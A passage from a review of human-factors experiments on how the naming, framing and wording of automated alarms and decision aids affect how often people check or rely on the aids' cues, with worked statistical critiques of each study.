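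The comparison with alarms is natural, because complying with an alarm usually means acting and ignoring one means doing nothing. The early version of Bar-Eli and colleagues' goalkeeper paper lists both "action bias" and "commission bias" among its keywords. But the two biases should lead people to respond differently to green lights. Someone who simply prefers action should be uneasy about letting any container pass, whatever the colour of the light, while someone with Günzler and Manzey's commission bias should be comfortable letting one pass on a green light because the aid recommends it. The green-light results in the fourth plant experiment fit commission bias better.

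Norm theory can still account for them if the cue sets the norm. Intervening would be normal after a red light, and doing nothing would be normal after a green one. A person who goes against the cue and is wrong has departed from the norm, and so should feel worse about the error. Action bias and commission bias would then have the same source.

On this version, a label might matter after all, because declining a suggestion from an "assistant" sounds more ordinary than ignoring an "alarm", which sounds like negligence. The neutral name should therefore make it easier to dismiss a cue without looking. Günzler and Manzey's participants apparently didn't find it easier, possibly because "assistant system" is too broad a term to suggest anything different from an alarm. In the abstract of a German talk, *Alarm! Was nun?*, Manzey (2015) describes alarm systems as a simple form of automated assistance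 system. Participants who thought of the aid this way could have treated its cue as an alarm.

### Two experiments, two changes

The new study and the earlier one differed in both the risk of the task and the description of the aid. Two of the four possible combinations are therefore missing:

| | Higher-risk task | Low-risk task |
|---|---|---|
| "Alarm system" | Earlier study | Missing |
| "Assistant system" | Missing | Günzler and Manzey |

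Let R be the change in checking that results from lowering the risk, L the change that results from the new label, and D the effect of everything else that differed between the studies, such as the participants or the instructions. If these effects simply add up, the difference between the two studies is

R + L + D.

The effects of risk (R) and label (L) could add up to nearly zero even if neither is zero. For example, lower risk might reduce checking by 15 percentage points while the word "assistant" raises it by 15, perhaps because people expect an assistant to leave more of the judgement to them. With only two of the four cells, we can't work out R and L separately.

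Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, though, because it would have to happen both in the group with 90% correct cues and in the group with 10%. The simpler reading is that neither change had a large effect on the pattern.

More seriously, the design may have made an effect unlikely to appear. According to the inequality above, a person checks at a PPV of 0.1 whenever a miss feels worse than losing 10c. If each check deducts 0.9 points, that threshold is 9 points. Suppose a miss feels like losing 40 points in a dangerous plant and 12 in a harmless task. The miss feels 70% less bad in the harmless task, but both losses exceed 9 points, so a person who follows the rule will check every cue in both.

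The other group couldn't have revealed a change in the fear of misses either. People whose cues are 90% correct can avoid a miss on an alarm by following it, so how bad a miss feels shouldn't affect whether they check. PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9 demonstrate the asymmetry well but are poor for measuring what influences it. A condition in which people are already divided, such as a PPV of 0.1 in the fourth plant experiment, would be better because a new label could push checking up or down.

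Finding similar results in two conditions also does not show that the conditions are equivalent. Suppose checking rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and each group has 16 members, as in the second plant experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups would then extend about 18 points in each direction. The groups could have the same average even if the label changed checking by 15 points in the wider population.

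To rule out such an effect, researchers first have to decide the smallest difference that would matter. If they choose 10 points and the true difference is zero, a standard equivalence test requires roughly 107 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 10 points or more. The four plant experiments had between 10 and 16 people per group.

Later evidence also suggests that risk matters. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) varied the perceived risk within one experiment and found that participants re-checked more when the risk seemed higher.

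Manzey and colleagues described the 2013 findings as first results and wanted more research before anyone made such a far-reaching claim. The following year, however, Manzey wrote in the abstract of a talk that the asymmetry was apparently not specific to alarms and seemed to generalise to decision support systems. He didn't mention any new experiment there that would justify the greater confidence.

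### Monitoring already gives misses a special status

Someone who monitors a process with an aid called an assistant is still there to find problems. Missing one is a failure at that job, even if the product is trivial and no one could get hurt, whereas raising a false alarm is more like being too careful. A miss can therefore feel worse than a false alarm in a low-risk task, so uneven checking in such a task doesn't prove that people defer to automated cues in general.

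Removing this imbalance means changing the task as well as the name. Participants could sort parts into two ordinary categories, say left-handed and right-handed fittings, with one click for either answer and equal points for both. No part would be faulty, and neither answer would mean doing nothing. If people still checked a "left" cue that was correct 10% of the time far more than one that was correct 90% of the time, neither a fear of misses nor a preference for action could explain it. Commission bias could explain it, and so could a habit of never dismissing a cue without checking it, though these may be the same thing.

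It is also unclear how generally people regard misses as worse than false alarms. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) found that people's choices among warning signals fit best with a rule of thumb that treats the two errors alike. But a person who considers them equally bad when comparing systems might still be reluctant to dismiss a particular cue that could be the one correct warning in ten.

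## The same pictures presented as cancer screening or as tissue sorting

*Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer, tested an alarm framing and a neutral one in one experiment. The 72 participants, students at two Israeli universities, searched blurry pictures for the digit 3 with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Half read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and half that they were sorting tissue with a decision aid.

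### One task, two descriptions

Each picture contained nine digits in three rows. It appeared for one second, with the aid's cue below it as a coloured bar and a written message. Students could answer straight away or click a "re-check" button to see the picture for another three seconds. A right answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and a re-check lost 2. Students could also earn a cash bonus based on their points.

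The two groups read different descriptions of this task and saw different cues:

| | Alarm framing | Neutral framing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cancer screening | Sorting two types of tissue |
| Name of the aid | Alarm system | Decision aid |
| Cue for a 3 | Red, "target" | Dark blue, "tissue A" |
| Cue for no 3 | Green, "no target" | Light blue, "tissue B" |

Students practised without the aid for two blocks of 40 pictures and used it for two blocks of 80. Each student worked with one of three aids. The researchers give the PPVs and NPVs and a base rate of 0.5. If that means half the pictures contained a 3, the rest of this table follows:

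| Per block of 80 pictures | False-alarm-prone aid | Balanced aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| NPV | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "Target" cues | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms among them | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| "No target" cues | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Misses among them | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| All cues correct | 65% | 80% | 65% |

The false-alarm-prone aid reported a target in three out of four pictures. Both it and the miss-prone aid were less accurate than the balanced aid, with a d′ of about 1.0 against 1.7. Wiczorek and Meyer describe the three aids as having different thresholds, but changing only the threshold would not have changed d′. Comparing either of the less accurate aids with the balanced one therefore mixes the effect of the kind of error with that of the number of errors. Comparing the two less accurate aids with each other avoids this problem.

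The researchers don't mention telling students how accurate the aid was or whether each answer was right. Without the true figures that participants in the chemical plant study received, these students could have held on longer to a first impression from the aid's name.

### What a second look was worth

A right answer was worth 20 points more than a wrong one, and a re-check lost 2 points. By the checking rule, a re-check was worthwhile when

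20 × (e − r) > 2, or e − r > 0.1.

It had to cut the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points under both framings, because the scoring was the same.

How much a re-check really helped is harder to say, because students had already glimpsed the picture and could combine what they saw with the cue. In the earlier digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students without cues had a d′ of about 0.9 at first and 1.2 to 1.4 later, after seeing each picture for two seconds. Suppose the glimpse in the 2016 experiment gave a d′ of 1 and a re-check raised it to 2, and that students combined the picture and the cue as well as possible:

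| Share of such cues that are correct | Error after the glimpse | Error after a re-check | Average gain from a re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | 11% | −0.5 points |
| 60% | 29% | 15% | +0.8 points |

On these assumptions, someone who cared only about points would mostly re-check the cues that were right 60% of the time, which were the "target" cues of the false-alarm-prone aid and the "no target" cues of the miss-prone aid. This conclusion still holds, but only narrowly, if the d′ values are 0.7 and 1.4. These are averages, so re-checking some of the more reliable cues would still make sense when the glimpse was unclear.

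The framing could change this by making a miss feel worse. If a miss felt like losing 40 points instead of 20, a re-check would be worthwhile once it cut the chance of a miss by 5 percentage points. Students who thought they were looking for cancer should then have re-checked more "no target" cues in particular, because people miss targets by accepting those cues when they are wrong.

### More re-checks with one aid out of three

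Students re-checked more often under the alarm framing than under the neutral one (F(1,66) = 4.23, p < 0.05). An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so a larger value is harder to attribute to chance. Students also re-checked "no target" (or "tissue B") cues more often than the opposite cues (F(1,66) = 16.75, p < 0.001). This held under both framings, but the alarm framing increased re-checks of "no target" cues more than of "target" cues (F = 5.26).

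The effect of the framing also depended on the aid (F(2,66) = 3.14, p < 0.05). Of all the groups, students with the false-alarm-prone aid re-checked most under the alarm framing and least under the neutral one. Students with the balanced and miss-prone aids fell in between under both framings. Wiczorek and Meyer report that re-checking varied with the framing only for the false-alarm-prone aid.

*Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* gives a different impression in its abstract, which reports that raising the risk led to more re-checks with all the aids and that the effect was stronger with the false-alarm-prone one.

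The researchers plot the re-check rates without listing them in the text, but the F values allow an estimate of which version is more accurate. If there were six groups of 12 and framing had the same effect on the balanced and miss-prone aids, the overall difference between framings is about 0.5 standard deviations, measured by how much students in the same group differed. That is the average of about 1.3 standard deviations for the false-alarm-prone aid and less than 0.1 for each of the others. The overall difference therefore mostly reflects a large change among the 24 students who had the false-alarm-prone aid, so the results section is more accurate.

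Neither re-checking nor the effect of the framing changed significantly between the two blocks. If the alarm framing had only given students a wrong idea of the aid's accuracy, its effect should have weakened with experience. But the students got no feedback, so they may have learned little from 160 pictures.

The other is that the aid did not significantly change which cue students re-checked more. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected students to re-check whichever cue was less accurate more often, in line with the checking rule. In the chemical plant, cue accuracy had a large effect on checking. Here the predictive values varied much less, from 0.6 to 0.8, and the experiment provides no firm evidence that students' checking depended on them.

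### The asymmetry effect

Wiczorek and Meyer designed the experiment to investigate the asymmetry effect. In several earlier experiments, misses had lowered only reliance, but false alarms had lowered both compliance and reliance, even though reliance should depend only on the negative predictive value.

In some of the earlier experiments, one of the aid's two cues was always right, which may have made the contrast between them unusually obvious. Wiczorek and colleagues (2012) therefore made both cues fallible. Their students had to decide whether each blurred grid contained a "threat". Two groups had an aid with an NPV of 0.9 and a PPV of 0.75 or 0.95. The other two had an aid with a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers measured reliance by how much a green cue reduced students' readiness to report a threat, compared with having no cue.

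Students relied on the green cues when the PPV was 0.95 but showed no reliance on them when it was 0.75, although the green cues were right nine times in ten in both groups. By contrast, lowering the NPV did not significantly reduce compliance with the red cues.

One explanation, from Rice and McCarley, is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. That is plausible for a smoke detector, which is silent when it misses a fire. But Wiczorek and colleagues found the effect even though they showed a cue on every trial and told students whether each answer was right, which made misses as visible as false alarms. They suggested that people might still pay more attention to alarms, or might fear misses more than false alarms. On the second account, any sign that the aid is poor, including a false alarm, makes people stop relying on it, because relying on a poor aid leads to misses.

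The 2016 experiment tested whether the asymmetry effect also appears in re-checks, and whether a less threatening framing removes it. Under the alarm framing, students with the false-alarm-prone aid often re-checked both cues, including the "no target" cues, which were right 80% of the time. Under the neutral framing, they re-checked both much less. Wiczorek and Meyer interpret this as evidence that perceived risk determines the strength of the effect.

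Frequent re-checks of both cues could also have a simpler cause. Students with the balanced aid re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even though both were equally accurate. Suppose they re-checked 45% of "no target" cues and 30% of "target" cues. If a lower PPV raised only the rate for "target" cues, to 45%, students would re-check both cues equally often even though false alarms had not affected their view of the "no target" cue.

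A better test would compare the "no target" cues of the false-alarm-prone aid with those of the balanced aid, because these cues were right 80% of the time with either aid. More re-checks with the false-alarm-prone aid would suggest that its false alarms had made people doubt its other cue. Wiczorek and Meyer do not report this comparison. They predicted that the framing would change how students with the false-alarm-prone aid treated each of its cues, but the interaction of framing, aid and type of cue was not significant.

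### Reluctance to miss a target

The extra re-checks of "no target" cues are the firmest result in the experiment. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute them to a reluctance to miss something important. They suggest that a PPV of 0.8 may seem good enough, while an NPV of 0.8 already seems too low. They cite the plant experiments, in which a small drop in a high NPV led to a large drop in reliance. For future studies, they recommend a balanced aid with predictive values of at least 0.95, so that people have little reason to doubt either cue.

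This explanation does not easily account for the neutral framing, where students also re-checked "tissue B" cues more than "tissue A" cues. Neither type of tissue was supposed to be dangerous, and the researchers had chosen the names and colours to make the two answers equivalent. However, they point out that only "tissue A" pictures contained a 3, so students sorting tissue were still trying to detect a target. They may have been just as reluctant to miss it.

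Another possible reason is that students can stop looking once they spot a 3, but otherwise have to rule out all nine digits. One second may not be enough for that, especially when the digits are blurry. A second look would then remove more uncertainty when there is no 3, which was the case for most "no target" and "tissue B" cues. In the checking rule, e − r would be larger after those cues, so even students who felt no reluctance and cared only about points would re-check them more often.

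The pictures were the same under both framings, so difficulty in ruling out a 3 can't explain why the preference for re-checking "no target" cues was stronger under the alarm framing. A greater fear of misses does explain this, but it should also have had a large effect on students with the miss-prone aid. That aid gave its "no target" cue for three pictures out of four and was wrong about 40% of them. Anyone worried about missing cancer had far more reason to re-check with this aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, which missed only four targets per block. Yet students with the miss-prone aid re-checked at a medium rate under both framings, when they could easily have re-checked more.

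Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that they can't explain why the framing made no difference with the balanced and miss-prone aids. They suggest that only people with false-alarm-prone aids may be sensitive to risk, but this restates the result. They conclude that the experiment supports reluctance to miss a target as an explanation, but not conclusively.

Experiments without a threatening story don't show a consistent fear of misses. Ugarov and colleagues used a context-neutral task in which people decided how much real money to pay for warning signals of different quality. People paid less for worse signals, but the reduction was too small. They did not fully account for the losses from false alarms when the bad event was unlikely, or for the losses from misses when it was likely. A general fear of misses would not produce the second result, so the fear may depend on what people think they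 could miss.

### Perceived risk as the link

Wiczorek and Meyer call their two framings the high-risk and low-risk conditions. They draw on the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, who argued that the source of a risk and the situation both affect how large it seems. Here the source was cancer and the situation was working with an alarm system. In 2012, Wiczorek and Linda Onnasch had proposed that risk could change how an aid's properties affect people's decisions. For example, the same false alarm rate could affect behaviour more when a situation seems risky than when it seems safe.

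The 2016 result roughly fits that pattern, because the framing changed how people responded to one aid but not to the others. But the researchers don't report asking students how risky the task seemed. The students knew they were looking for digits, and no patient could come to harm. The alarm framing may have made a miss seem serious to them, or it may have changed something else.

The framing may have changed how often students expected to see a target. Most people who attend cancer screening don't have cancer, so an alarm system that reports a target in three pictures out of four looks suspicious. Nobody knows how common "tissue A" should be, so a decision aid that gives three samples out of four that label doesn't look suspicious. This difference would matter most for the false-alarm-prone aid, where the framing had its effect. If students came to see that aid as unreliable, they might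 have re-checked its "no target" cues too. This explanation is uncertain because students should have learned from the practice blocks that targets were common, but it fits the results for the three aids better than fear of misses does. Researchers could test it by telling both groups beforehand that half the pictures contain a target.

In studies of more tangible risks, people often do check more, though these studies also have problems. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator where the car steered and kept its speed automatically, so they could watch videos. The first drive was in sunny weather. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. The share of time they spent looking at the video fell from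 42% to 27%, and the average number of times they took control rose from 1.3 to 3.3.

The swerves also gave drivers direct evidence that the system was performing worse, so part of the change may reflect doubts about its reliability rather than the greater risk. The two drives always came in the same order, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would have worked against their result, because people usually trust automation more as they use it. They describe the earlier evidence as inconsistent. In one study, people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions were more costly, but in another, drivers followed navigation suggestions as much in riskier situations as in safer ones.

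Real money doesn't always make people more cautious either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports a 2026 experiment in which some participants had money at stake. The stakes did not significantly increase how often people declined to answer, whether or not they could ask an AI. Participants with money at stake did answer more accurately, so they seem to have cared about it. Declining to answer differs from checking, but both are ways to avoid committing to a doubtful answer.

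Risk may also affect whether trust influences behaviour. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that an aid's errors change people's behaviour through trust only when depending on the aid involves some risk and people have a clear choice about doing so. If they are right, a threatening framing could strengthen the effect of trust on behaviour without making people trust the aid any less. Wiczorek and Meyer report no measure of trust, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

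### How firm the result is

If the researchers divided the students equally, each combination of aid and framing had 12 people. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of framing on any one aid extends about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The estimates near zero for the balanced and miss-prone aids are therefore compatible with a substantial effect. The true effect for the false-alarm-prone aid, estimated at 1.3, could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.1. That estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because in small studies an estimate usually has to be large to be statistically significant.

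The evidence that the framing mattered more for one aid than for the others is barely statistically significant. With these group sizes, an interaction is significant at the 5% level when F is at least 3.136, and the researchers report 3.14. The p-value is about 0.0498, so a slightly different choice by one or two students could have made the result nonsignificant.

The analysis also had four factors (framing, aid, type of cue and block), which give 15 possible main effects and interactions. If none of these were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 54% chance of at least one significant result. The overall effect of framing is more credible than this suggests, because Wiczorek and Meyer predicted it, but they also predicted that it would appear with all three aids, and it did not.

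Under the neutral framing, students re-checked less with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the balanced one, although the false-alarm-prone aid made nearly twice as many errors. Neither the checking rule nor the asymmetry effect predicts this, which is another reason for caution. The 12 students in that group may have happened to dislike re-checking, which would have made the effect of the framing look larger than it was. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers assigned students to the groups at random. Students took part in sessions of up to eight people, so if everyone in a session had the same framing, differences between sessions could have added to the problem.

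Even if the difference is real, nobody can tell how much of it came from the aid's name, because the cover story, the colours and the cue words also changed. Two shades of blue are harder to tell apart than red and green. With "target", people know what to look for, but they have to remember that "tissue A" means a 3. The cancer cover story was probably the strongest suggestion of danger, and designers who rename a product usually can't change what it is for.

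The finding does not clearly contradict the unchanged pattern that Günzler and Manzey reported in 2013. Their cues were right 10% or 90% of the time, and the framing might matter only for cues of moderate accuracy. The effect may also be smaller than it appears in one experiment, or too small to detect in the other.

The paper reports how often students re-checked but not how they answered, so it is unclear whether the extra re-checks under the alarm framing helped them. Wiczorek and Meyer wanted the experiment repeated with pictures that suit both stories. Grids that contain either a 3 or an 8 would work, since both answers would then depend on finding something. No one seems to have published such a repetition. Wiczorek and Meyer used a similar task in their 2019 experiment on trust and self-confidence, but they varied the aid's accuracy and the feedback, not the framing.

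A study of the name itself could use only the false-alarm-prone aid and have four groups. Two would see the cancer story with red and green cues, and two would see the tissue story with blue cues. In each pair, the aid would be called an "alarm system" for one group and a "decision aid" for the other. If the name had an average effect of half a standard deviation, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting it with 32 students per group, or 128 in all.

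## Changing the wording or the stated source of an aid's advice

Wiczorek and Meyer changed the whole framing of their task. Other researchers have changed smaller parts of an aid's description, such as the wording of its verdicts, the reason given for its failures or the identity of the adviser. Most measured how often people agreed with the aid or how much they trusted it.

Neither outcome reliably measures how often people check an aid's cues. For example, if an aid is right 80% of the time and a group agrees with 90% of its cues, the group may have checked half the cues perfectly and followed the rest, or it may have checked none and rejected one in ten at random.

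### False alarms in neutral words

In *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, Rice and McCarley (2011) asked young adults to search simulated X-ray images of baggage. An aid gave its advice in a text message at the start of each trial, and a second message gave feedback at the end. Some aids were prone to false alarms and others to misses, but they were equally reliable overall. Both kinds of error appeared as text and led to feedback, so neither was easier to notice.

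In the first experiment, people still performed worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, and used it less. In the second, the researchers presented the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments, and the gap between the effects of false alarms and misses shrank. Rice and McCarley suggest that designers could encourage better use of imperfect aids by changing how they frame a diagnosis.

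Such an improvement was possible because, as Wiczorek and colleagues point out, one of the aid's two verdicts was always right. When an aid that made only false alarms gave a "no target" verdict, e in the checking rule was zero, and the best response was to accept the verdict at once. Anyone who began to doubt those verdicts because of the false alarms lost accuracy without gaining anything.

It matters which messages the researchers replaced, and their abstract doesn't quote them. If 50 of 100 bags contain a knife, and an aid flags all 50 plus 30 harmless bags, its PPV is 50/80, or about 0.63. Changing all 80 flags to read "inspect this bag" leaves the PPV at 0.63. But if only the 30 false alarms read "inspect this bag", a screener can soon learn that those bags are harmless and that every other flag is correct, which makes the aid perfectly accurate. A designer could use only the first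 version, because anyone who could identify the false alarms in advance would remove them.

A change affects only the wording of an aid's messages if exactly one new message replaces each old one and appears on the same trials. The change from "target" to "tissue A" in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment meets this condition.

Even if Rice and McCarley's rewording passes too, it's unclear whether the new wording changed how much people checked the aid's cues. As *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* notes, earlier studies of the asymmetry effect didn't let participants re-check. The neutral messages may have made people more willing to accept the aid's verdicts, or they may have made people search the image more carefully, since the wording didn't present the aid as having found anything and so left more of the work to them. Either change could improve performance,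 but the first means less checking and the second means more.

The problem that the rewording reduced doesn't always appear. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate it in another baggage task. Participants worked alone or with an aid prone to misses or to false alarms, under a points system that favored reporting targets, favored not reporting them, or favored neither. They said "target" faster with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, which is reasonable if the miss-prone aid's "target" verdicts are rarely wrong. But the study found no general difference between false alarms and misses in how much they harmed accuracy or response times. The researchers didn't test the neutral wording again, so the evidence for its effect rests on the 2011 experiment.

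People's performance with plain verdicts leaves a lot of room for improvement, even when the aid is very accurate. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images for a knife with a text-based aid that was right 93% of the time. Of several models of how people might combine the aid's diagnosis with what they see, the least efficient came closest to their actual performance. The experiments varied the timing of the verdict and features of the search, but not the wording.

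### Reasons for an aid's failures

A description can also explain why an aid goes wrong. Bisantz and Seong (2000), in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids*, studied how the cause of an aid's failures affected people's trust in it and use of it. In the abstract of this version, which preceded a 2001 journal version, they report "some support" for factors in their theoretical framework and say that the experiment demonstrated a trust scale developed from data. The abstract doesn't include the sample size, the aid's accuracy or the direction of either effect, so it doesn't show whether the stated cause made people use the aid more or less.

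The manipulation is still worth separating from a change of name, because the cause of an aid's errors can be useful information even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose an aid gives 100 cues, 20 of them wrong, and a perfect check is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 30%. If the errors come from random faults, every cue has a 20% chance of being wrong and none is worth checking. If instead an opponent is corrupting the data and targets the ten most important cues, five of those ten might be wrong, along with 15 of the other 90. The operator should then check the important ten and accept the rest. Two groups given different explanations could therefore have good reasons to check different cues, even though both aids are right 80% of the time. Calling the aid an "assistant" gives the operator no information about where the errors are.

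Measuring how much people use an aid also leaves out what they do while using it. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, treats using an aid and monitoring it as separate decisions. An operator who switches an aid on for every case counts as a full user, whether they inspect all its output or look away.

### Novices, experts, people and machines

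In a University of Illinois dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had participants screen airline luggage with advice attributed to a person or an automated aid, described as a "novice" or an "expert". Researchers call this described level of expertise the adviser's pedigree. The advice was either high or low in accuracy, so Madhavan could compare different descriptions of equally accurate advisers. Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann, who supervised the dissertation, published a paper with a nearly identical title in 2007.

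People depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" person. Once the advisers made errors, however, people depended more on an "expert" person than on an "expert" machine, and compliance and reliance fell significantly for the machine relative to the person. Yet people always reported more trust in automation than in humans, so trust ratings would have wrongly predicted which expert they depended on more. The outcomes were agreement, trust and perceived reliability, and the abstract does not mention a count of how often people checked.

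The description affected beliefs as well as behaviour. After people had seen how accurate the advisers were, their estimates of reliability still depended on the combination of source and pedigree. This is what one would expect if people start with an impression and revise it as evidence comes in. Say that one person expects an "expert" to be right 90% of the time and another expects 60% from a "novice", and that each gives this expectation as much weight as 20 observed cues. Both then see 70 correct cues out of 100. Their new estimates are

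expert: (18 + 70) / 120 ≈ 73%

novice: (12 + 70) / 120 ≈ 68%.

A gap of 30 percentage points has shrunk to five, but it hasn't disappeared.

The fall in use of the expert machine is harder to explain this way. If people expected more from the machine and gave equal weight to both expectations, the same evidence would leave their estimate for the machine higher. Their estimate for the machine can end up lower if they hold their belief about machines less firmly. For example, someone might expect an expert machine to be right 95% of the time and give that expectation the weight of ten cues, but expect 90% from an expert person and give that the weight of 50. After each gives 70 correct cues out of 100, the estimates are about 72% for the machine and 77% for the person. People might also think that a human expert will recover from a mistake, but that a machine that fails once has a fault that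 will recur.

Low expectations can also cause problems. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) linked describing a new aid as a "novice" to greater sensitivity to "easy" errors, in which the aid misses something the operator readily sees. An operator who already doubts an aid may take one obvious miss as proof that the doubt was justified.

Later findings differ on whether people favour machines. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose routes for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs, and the researchers described the advisers' expertise much as Madhavan and Wiegmann had done. Participants trusted the human adviser more, though a large enough difference between the advisers could reverse this. Pearson (2016) also compared human and automated decision aids and found that trust in the human one rose as people perceived more risk. People's preference for one source appears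 to depend on the setting, perhaps because the convoy task seemed more dangerous than a luggage task, or more like a job for human judgement.

"Expert" and "novice" are also much more direct claims about accuracy than "assistant" and "alarm". An operator who hears that an aid is a novice has reason to expect mistakes and check its cues more until experience shows otherwise, whereas an assistant could be good or bad at its job. The pedigree results therefore show that a description can change how people use advice of a given accuracy, but a neutral name would probably have a smaller effect.

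### A mild warning and a direct instruction

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports later experiments in which some participants were warned explicitly about the risk of relying on an aid. The participants had no medical background and were trained to find masses in mammograms. The aid marked suspicious areas with a red box. In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The sentence appeared in bold red type, and a reminder followed just before the task.

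Everyone then judged 400 images, half of which contained a mass. From the numbers of each kind of image, the aid's accuracy works out as follows:

| | Images | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the mass | 120 | |
| Box elsewhere, mass present | 40 | |
| Box, no mass present | 50 | |
| All boxes | 210 | 57% |
| No box, mass present | 40 | |
| No box, no mass present | 150 | |
| All images without a box | 190 | 79% |

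The choice of sentence had no detectable effect, even though the boxes were wrong often enough to give people good reason to look at the rest of the image. With 20 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about 0.6 standard deviations each way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

In the second experiment, Kunar and Watson strengthened the messages and explicitly told people either to use the boxes or to ignore them. People who received the strong warning made fewer false alarms and missed fewer targets when a box was in the wrong place, and they still benefited from correct boxes. The aid's accuracy was the same, so the wording made the difference. However, it worked partly through an explicit order, which the labels "assistant" and "alarm" do not contain, and a participant can follow an order to ignore the boxes without changing any belief about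 them.

The third experiment used the strong messages when only 10% of images contained a target, which is closer to real screening. The warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Kunar and Watson had expected people who knew about the aid's errors to search more thoroughly beyond the box, which should also have turned up some of the targets that the boxes failed to mark. The result looks more like people discounting the boxes than checking more of the image, although misses are harder to measure when targets are rare. As in the baggage studies, the image was in view throughout and the researchers inferred over-reliance from errors, so they had no separate count of checks.

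*Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) reports an experiment that recorded what people looked at when an automated decision maker presented a diagnosis along with its level of confidence. When the stated confidence was high, people examined fewer pieces of information and accepted the diagnosis more often, including when it was wrong. This is direct evidence that the presentation of a verdict can change how much people check it. Checking less was appropriate if confident diagnoses were right more often, even though people accepted a few errors as a result, but the stated confidence misled people if it was unrelated to accuracy.

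### More messages, more information

A cue can also include a confidence level, as in the graded alarms discussed with the chemical plant experiments. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared three formats in a simulated subway checkpoint. A binary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements. In the third format, the automated decision, the computer hid the images it classified as safe, so people inspected only those marked "Danger".

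Graduate students at Tsinghua University searched for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images. They had nine seconds per image and saw 100 images in each format. Separate groups used aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and Zhou told each group how accurate its aid was.

Zhou writes that "Danger" and "Safe" conveyed the same information in the binary and graded alarms. The expected frequencies in the paper contradict this. They imply the following chances that an image contained a forbidden item after each message:

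| Format and message | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: "Danger" | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Binary: "Safe" | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Graded: "Danger" | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Graded: "Warning" | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| Graded: "Possible safe" | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Graded: "Safe" | 9% | 5% | 2% |

With the least accurate aid, "Danger" was right half the time in one format and more than two-thirds of the time with the graded alarm, which moved the doubtful cases to "Warning". The graded alarm therefore changed the PPV of the same word, whereas a new label changes only the word.

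The extra messages can change which images are worth checking. Suppose again that errors in either direction are equally bad, and that a perfect check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 12%. With the 70% accurate aid and two messages, all 100 images are worth checking. With four messages, the 23 images marked "Safe" are no longer worth checking. An operator who checked less with the graded alarm would be responding to better information, not a friendlier format.

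That information didn't always help people. With the 90% accurate aid, they detected items significantly better with the binary alarm than with the graded one. Their average d′ with the graded alarm was 1.87, below the 2.56 that the aid reached alone. At 70% and 80% accuracy, detection didn't differ significantly between the two formats.

The expected frequencies don't support Zhou's suggestion that fine gradations lose their informational value when an aid is nearly always right. At 90% accuracy, the four messages reduce uncertainty about an image by 0.54 bits on average, compared with 0.46 bits for two messages. The gain is larger than at 70% accuracy, where the figures are 0.13 and 0.10. People did worse with the four messages even though these carried more information, so the difficulty must lie in using them. Zhou's other suggestion, that the ambiguous messages caused confusion, fits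 better. "Warning" sounds like an instruction to report a threat, but at every level of accuracy most images with that message were harmless.

Each accuracy group had only six people, so one or two who misunderstood the graded messages could have produced much of the drop. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. The study also didn't record whether participants checked the alarms, because the image stayed on screen with both binary and graded alarms and participants just gave their answers.

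Participants' comments afterwards are more suggestive. Those with the 70% accurate aid felt they had to check every "Safe" image carefully and found the automated decision unacceptable, while those with the 90% accurate aid were willing to follow the advice. The 90% group also gave the automated decision the highest trust ratings of the three formats, though only the ratings of perceived reliability differed significantly.

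The automated decision changed what people could do as well as what they knew. With the least accurate aid, it would hide 58 images in every 100, including nine of the 30 with a forbidden item, and the screener could not find those nine however suspicious they were. Zhou left the automated decision out of the performance comparison for that reason. An operator who distrusts an aid called an "assistant" can still check the data, but here the computer removed the images before the operator could decide whether to check them.

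## Names and descriptions of driving assistance

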